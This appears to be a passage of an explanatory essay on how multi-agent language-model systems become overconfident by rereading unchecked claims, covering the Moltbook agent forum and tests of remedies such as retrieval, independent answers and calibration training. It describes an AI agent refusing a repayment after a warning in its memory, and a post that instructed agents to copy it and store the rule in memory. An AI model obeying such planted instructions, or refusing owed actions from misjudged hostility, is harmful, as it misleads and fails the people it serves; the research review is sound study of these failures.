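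floomf2653 believes that GLM-5.2's warning and the new line in memory led Opus 4.6 to refuse repayment. The timing fits, but Opus 4.6 also gave a plainer reason, that paying would use up its balance and conflict with its goal. The warning was not baseless either, since somebody had just broken into the account and many people really were pressing for payment. The agents' error was to treat all of them as one hostile campaign.

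### Moltbook and the problem of knowing who wrote what

The AI Village is small enough for observers to trace a claim from one agent to the next. That is much harder on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean religion and hostility to humans had drawn worldwide attention. These posts could have been large-scale confidence spirals, but only if agents rather than people were responsible for them.

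Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those prompted by a person. Many agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals of four hours or more. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a score of about 0.1, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give a score above 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting the agent.

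By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were under human influence and the rest were unclear. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments and posted nearly all of theirs on one day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so Li attributes them to a bot farm. Most of the "agents" counted as agreeing on Moltbook could therefore be one operator's scripts.

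The timing method can also misclassify accounts, because a person can schedule posts regularly and an agent with an unreliable connection will look irregular. Li validates the method mainly with a 44-hour shutdown, but explains its aftermath in two incompatible ways. Li writes in one passage that human-run accounts return first because every account has to log in again, and in another that autonomous agents return first because they need no manual reconfiguration. Myers (2026), in *Interaction-emergent risks in closed multi-agent systems*, notes that other papers cite the 54.8% figure without replicating it, so those citations add no independent support.

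Li also found that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weak evidence of human involvement, because timing could classify only four of the six originators. If each of those four had a 15.3% chance of being autonomous, there would be about a 51% chance ($0.847^4$) that none of them was. The themes also became less common after the shutdown, which is consistent with human involvement but would also happen if they were passing fads.

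The pattern of replies suggests that spirals were unlikely. Almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated in only about 1% of cases. An agent whose claims seldom come back to it has few chances to mistake them for confirmation. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise found only modest drift in what agents wrote, no convergence through direct interaction and no lasting shared references. According to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), each agent's context, such as its identity file and instructions, largely shaped its posts. These studies analysed texts, so agents could still have become more confident in what they were already saying.

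One post asked agents to write about daily life with their humans, copy the full invitation into all their future posts and save the rule in their memory. *Mind Viruses* (2026) traced most of the resulting posts to seven synchronized bots. Some other agents joined in, but there was no sign that their copies recruited any more agents, and these agents stopped when the bots did.

The invitation was an instruction rather than a factual claim, so agents may have had less reason to keep it. Still, the contrast with the Village is large. Village agents worked together on shared goals for weeks, read the same chat and started every session with their memory files, so a false claim in those files kept recurring. On Moltbook, other agents repeated the invitation only while the bots kept posting it.

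## Tests of remedies

If rereading unchecked text makes agents overconfident, removing part of the loop should make them less so. Some results already described fit this: hiding a model's first answer kept its confidence from rising, reasoning models resisted errors planted in their history, and debaters told the odds were even stayed closer to 50% confidence. Researchers have tested many other remedies, but most measured only accuracy, which leaves a gap because a remedy can improve accuracy without reducing overconfidence, or the reverse.

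### Outside evidence

Letting agents retrieve evidence had the largest effect. Pitre and colleagues ran the same questions under set-ups that differed in only one respect. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, retrieval reduced how often groups ended with a wrong answer from 74.6% to 36.4%. Averaged over four team compositions, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 76.3% on HotpotQA and from 15.3% to 51.0% on MuSiQue.

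Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly change the failure rate. Teams of seven made fewer reasoning errors, but they overrode a correct minority in 17.7% of debates, compared with 11.4% for teams of three. Adding a supervisor reduced wavering between answers but did not reduce failures, and assigning roles had no detectable effect.

Retrieval also made failures through premature consensus rarer, largely because it reduced failures overall. Premature consensus caused a larger share of the remaining failures, so agents with documents may have agreed just as quickly but reached the right answer more often. The comparison did not cover confidence. If confidence had stayed the same while failures fell by 38 points, overconfidence would also have fallen by 38 points.

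A search tool helps only if it finds information the agents lack. On medical exam questions, teams with a textbook search and assigned roles were right 64% of the time, about the same as teams with neither (62% to 65%). Model fees for the whole study were about $38 to $50, not counting time on a university's computers, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to retrieval. It may be harder to find a collection of documents that contains nothing copied from the agents.

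### Independent answers and fresh contexts

A remedy that takes less computation is to have agents answer before they read one another's outputs. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, five copies of a model either voted on their first answers or debated for five rounds and then voted. Voting immediately was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and used a fraction of the computation.

Pitre and colleagues found that debates reached the right answer 82.1% of the time when all agents agreed in the first round, before reading each other's answers, and 46.4% of the time when they ran longer. Agents agree sooner on easy questions, so this gap exaggerates the value of answering independently. Still, anyone relying on a unanimous group should find out whether the agents agreed before they saw each other's answers.

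Keeping disagreement visible also makes the next agent that reads the outputs less likely to abandon a right answer. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), Hu had models answer a question, read how many peers had chosen a different answer, and answer again. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers' answers were mixed. A shared board is more likely to show mixed answers if agents post their own first estimates, although models that share an error can still be unanimously wrong without copying each other.

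An agent working alone can get some of this independence from a fresh context, which contains the question but not the earlier conversation. Zhang and colleagues measured calibration turn by turn as a user tried to talk a model out of its answer to a trivia question and the model answered again. They computed the model's confidence in its second answer from token probabilities, once with the whole conversation in context and once with only the original question. Comparing their figures for the two conditions gives a test of the fresh context, though they do not make this comparison themselves.

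| Model | Calibration error with the conversation | Calibration error with only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.5% | 10.3% |

Removing the conversation lowered the error for all three models, most of all for Llama. This removed both the user's pressure and the model's own earlier answer, so it is unclear from the figures which of the two had raised the error. Qwen was poorly calibrated even before the user said anything, and a fresh context cannot fix that. An agent that starts afresh also loses what it has learned, unless the developer gives it the source documents without the conclusions.

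If the earlier answer has to stay in the context, the developer can present it as someone else's. When Kumaran and colleagues did this, their model no longer tended to stick with the answer. The models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested were less confident in an answer when it was presented as a user's than when it was presented as their own, but they were still overconfident. Relabelling takes almost no effort, but neither study tested it over repeated readings.

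### Weighing peers by their record

An agent that cannot tell whether a claim is correct may still be able to judge how reliable its source is. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a history of four peers' answers to five past questions. Each model first read only this history, wrote a profile of each peer and named the most reliable one. It then answered a new question after reading the peers' answers to it and its own profiles. The researchers separated the two steps because small models that received everything at once had mostly ignored the history.

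The model was tested with two kinds of peer group. In one, all four peers tried to be right, but one was much stronger than the others. In the other, one peer was always right and three argued for wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 90 multiple-choice questions when the model could read its peers' reasoning.

| Model | No peers | Honest peers, no profiles | Honest peers, profiles | Deceptive peers, no profiles | Deceptive peers, profiles |
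|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 75.6 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 87.8 | 98.9 |

Profiles added five to ten correct answers out of 90 when peers were deceptive, but at most four when peers were honest, a gain that could be due to chance.

The test suits the method because every group contained one reliable peer, which the model only had to find. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the peer with the good record was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%. The history, as they define it, contains the peers' past answers but not the correct answers, so the model has to judge for itself who was right. An agent that forecasts deliveries could do better, because it can look up which past deliveries were late.

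An author's good record does not show that their report is independent. If four authors with excellent records all relied on the same newsletter, their posts together would provide only as much evidence as one report. The method also needs an extra step to write the profiles, and its prompts get longer with every peer and every past question.

### Confidence as a signal

Agents could instead give more weight to more confident peers, which helps only if those peers are more often right. Self-reported confidence is a poor guide to whether an agent is right. In debates run by Pitre and colleagues, agents ended up almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. The researchers advise against using self-reported confidence alone to decide whom to trust or when to stop the debate.

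*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) tested whether confidence scores work better when rescaled to fit a model's accuracy on separate questions. Two models debated, and each message carried a rescaled score. When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama 3.1 70B on general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 78.3% without scores to 83.3% with rescaled token probabilities as the scores.

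Part of that gain could come from how the system picked a final answer when the two models disagreed. Without scores it chose at random, and with scores it took the more confident model's answer. But the average accuracy of the models' individual final answers also rose, from about 78% to 82%, so most of the improvement seems to have happened during the debate.

When GPT-4o-mini debated Phi-4, using raw token probabilities as confidence scores raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.8% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but not on general-knowledge questions. Accuracy on the general-knowledge questions was 80.5% without scores, 80.1% with raw token probabilities and 83.5% with rescaled ones. Confidence stated as a percentage helped even without rescaling (82.9%, compared with 83.4% after rescaling). In general-knowledge cases where one model was right, the other was wrong and their scores differed,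 the right model had the higher raw token probability 60.8% of the time before the models read each other's outputs. After one round, this fell to 27.3%, so trusting the more confident model would have been worse than tossing a coin. The disagreements that remain after a round are probably harder, which may explain part of the drop. Rescaling raised the figure after one round to 57.5%.

Hu found that, in larger groups, showing agents their peers' confidence did not affect how often they settled on a wrong answer. Increasing the group size from six agents to 24 made no difference either.

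*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tested two remedies. The first was reinforcement learning that rewarded models for stating calibrated confidence scores and for answering correctly after reading their peers' scores. The second, which needed no training, was to sample ten first answers instead of five and start the debate with the five that differed most from one another. The table shows the published accuracies averaged over eight test sets, two of which are subsets of a third.

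| Procedure | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Vote without debate | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Debate from diverse answers | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| The same, with training to pick the best answer | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| The same, with training to state and use confidence | 75.1% | 70.6% |

Comparing the last two rows best isolates the effect of confidence, because both include diverse starting answers and extra training. Confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. These gains are modest for a round of reinforcement learning, and the results do not show whether the agents became less overconfident.

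Diverse starting answers raised the share of questions on which at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. But average accuracy rose over ordinary debate by only about 5 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama, so the groups often failed to adopt a right answer that one of their members had given.

### Training for calibration and hedging

Zhang and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a small separate network to estimate from the model's internal state whether its answer was right. For each turn of the conversation, they sorted answers into groups by the model's original confidence and trained the network to predict each group's accuracy. On the trivia questions, this cut the second-turn calibration error from 26.4% to 2.3% for Llama, from 33.4% to 3.1% for Qwen and from 15.5% to 9.2% for Gemma. Networks trained on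 trivia worked nearly as well on two other sets of questions.

The estimates matched average accuracy much better than they separated right answers from wrong ones. Llama's Brier score improved only from 0.222 to 0.200, and a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. Such a network would help an agent lower its confidence overall, but often wouldn't identify which of its claims to doubt.

The network would not affect a spiral by itself, because the language model never receives its estimate and would go on writing confident notes. A developer would have to attach the estimate to each note or use it to decide when to check a claim. Zhang and colleagues also built a version in which the estimate influences the choice of words. It kept accuracy steadier under persuasion but has to evaluate several candidates for every token. Both versions need access to the model's internal state, which commercial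 providers rarely give. The pressure in these tests came from a persistent user, so it is uncertain how well the training would carry over to an agent reading its own notes.

Another approach is to reward agents for admitting they have no source. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t lie to your friends*, trained copies of Gemma 2 9B in a three-player game. One player receives a question but has no tools, so it asks two helpers. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of medical abstracts. Each helper decides whether to search and whether to mark its reply as a firm answer or a hedge. All three players share one reward, which depends on the final answer and shrinks slightly with every search.

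Suppose the Wikipedia helper has found a source and is right 80% of the time, while the PubMed helper is guessing and is right 20% of the time. If both sound certain, the first player must choose at random and is right 50% of the time. If the guesser hedges, the first player can follow the other helper and be right 80% of the time. Because the players share the reward, the guesser gains by admitting that it is guessing.

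Training made the model's hedges match its accuracy better than prompting alone did. The training also penalized searching, and the model learned to search less. On medical questions, the agent with PubMed searched 23% of the time instead of 98%, and its score for overlap with the correct answer fell only from 0.577 to 0.568. But on unfamiliar questions about obscure subjects, the agent with Wikipedia searched 36% of the time instead of 99%, and its score fell from 0.521 to 0.434. A search penalty can therefore teach an agent to skip searches it needs.

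When Eisenstein and colleagues told the first player which helper was speaking, the helpers' hedges became a much poorer guide to accuracy. The first player could rely on the helper's identity instead, so the helpers had less reason to hedge. This is a problem for combining hedging with track records, at least if the agents train together.

### Reflection, filters and steering

Hu argues that it is difficult to let agents influence one another while filtering out only the harmful changes of mind. A change of mind is harmful when an agent abandons a right answer, so the filter must determine whether the first answer was right. If it has only the model's own signals, its accuracy is limited by how well those signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

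Hu measured how well signals such as stated confidence, token probabilities and internal states distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Across six families of models, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter that caught 95% of harmful changes also blocked most of the other changes, and it worked no better than a simple confidence cut-off.

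Asking a model to reflect does not reliably give it the knowledge it lacks. A classifier that read one model's written reasons for changing its answer scored 0.46 at telling harmful changes from the rest, no better than chance. Small models trained to reason scored between 0.64 and 0.73 at recognizing their own right answers, within the range of ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues found that reminding a model to be cautious about a user's feedback protected its accuracy less than telling it how confident it had been. In experiments by He and colleagues, telling models they might be wrong hardly reduced belief entrenchment.

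Hu also tested steering, which adds or subtracts the average difference between a model's internal states for right and wrong answers while the model works. Steering changed how often models revised, but at moderate strengths it did not make them revise more wisely. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effects on harmful and other revisions never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points at those strengths.

Strong steering had a more selective effect on the small Qwen2.5 3B. The model abandoned right answers about 34% of the time, down from 96%, and wrong answers about 68% of the time, down from 98%. Hu does not consider this a usable remedy because it prevents so many beneficial revisions. It might still be acceptable in a system where most peers are likely to be misleading, but steering had no comparable effect on Llama.

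How well a crude filter works depends on how often peers are wrong. In one set of 452 revisions by Qwen2.5 7B, 333 abandoned a right answer. A rule never to revise would have kept those 333 right answers and lost at most 119 corrections, or fewer if some of the 119 replaced one wrong answer with another, which Hu also counts as beneficial. But Hu had the peers disagree with the model every time. Among well-informed peers, the same rule would keep the model from learning anything from them.

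### Whether only outside checks work

Hu concludes that debate cannot be used to certify its own results and recommends outside verifiers or better calibration. Hu's experiments used no retrieval or other tools, so the evidence for outside checks comes mainly from Pitre and colleagues. The argument about filters also concerns a harder task than stopping a spiral.

An agent has to know what is true to sort good revisions from bad ones, but it can avoid a spiral just by not counting the same evidence more than once. Hiding earlier answers, starting afresh and answering independently can therefore all work without any new facts. In the delivery example, these remedies could keep the agent's confidence at 75%, where the newsletter's remark left it, but they could not show whether this delivery will be late.

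Calibration training also depends on checking answers, although the model checks nothing when it answers. The researchers had to know which answers were right to train the network, rescale the scores or reward hedging. These methods apply the results of earlier checks to new questions, and they may fail when those questions are of a different kind. For example, an agent that has learned when to be 75% sure about trivia may still misjudge how sure to be about suppliers.

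The experiments suggest that limiting what an agent rereads can prevent unwarranted confidence, but that making the agent more accurate usually requires information it does not have. They therefore do not support the claim that only outside checks work.

### The delivery date again

The agent judging the delivery can use both kinds of remedy. It writes down its own estimate of 50% before opening the message board, then checks what each of the four posts relies on. The first cites a newsletter's remark about a parts shortage, and the other three trace back to the first. The agent therefore counts the four posts as one report, raises its estimate to 75%, and keeps it there however many more posts repeat the claim.

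Next it looks up the supplier's shipping records. As calculated earlier, its confidence rises to 92% if they indicate a delay and falls to 43% if they indicate that the parts left on time.

Looking up the records would not be enough by itself. An agent that had counted the posts as four independent reports would start out 98.8% confident of a delay. After reading records that point to an on-time delivery, it would still be 95.3% confident, because a single check carries less weight than the three nonexistent reports the agent had counted.

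The agent also has to write its note so that the next session does not restart the loop. "Multiple sources expect a delay" would make the same mistake likely. A better note would be "One newsletter remark, repeated in four posts. Shipping records checked Tuesday, parts left on time. Chance of delay 43%." If the agent posts this to the board with a link to the records, other agents can check them, and those that only repeat the post will at least pass on where the claim came from.
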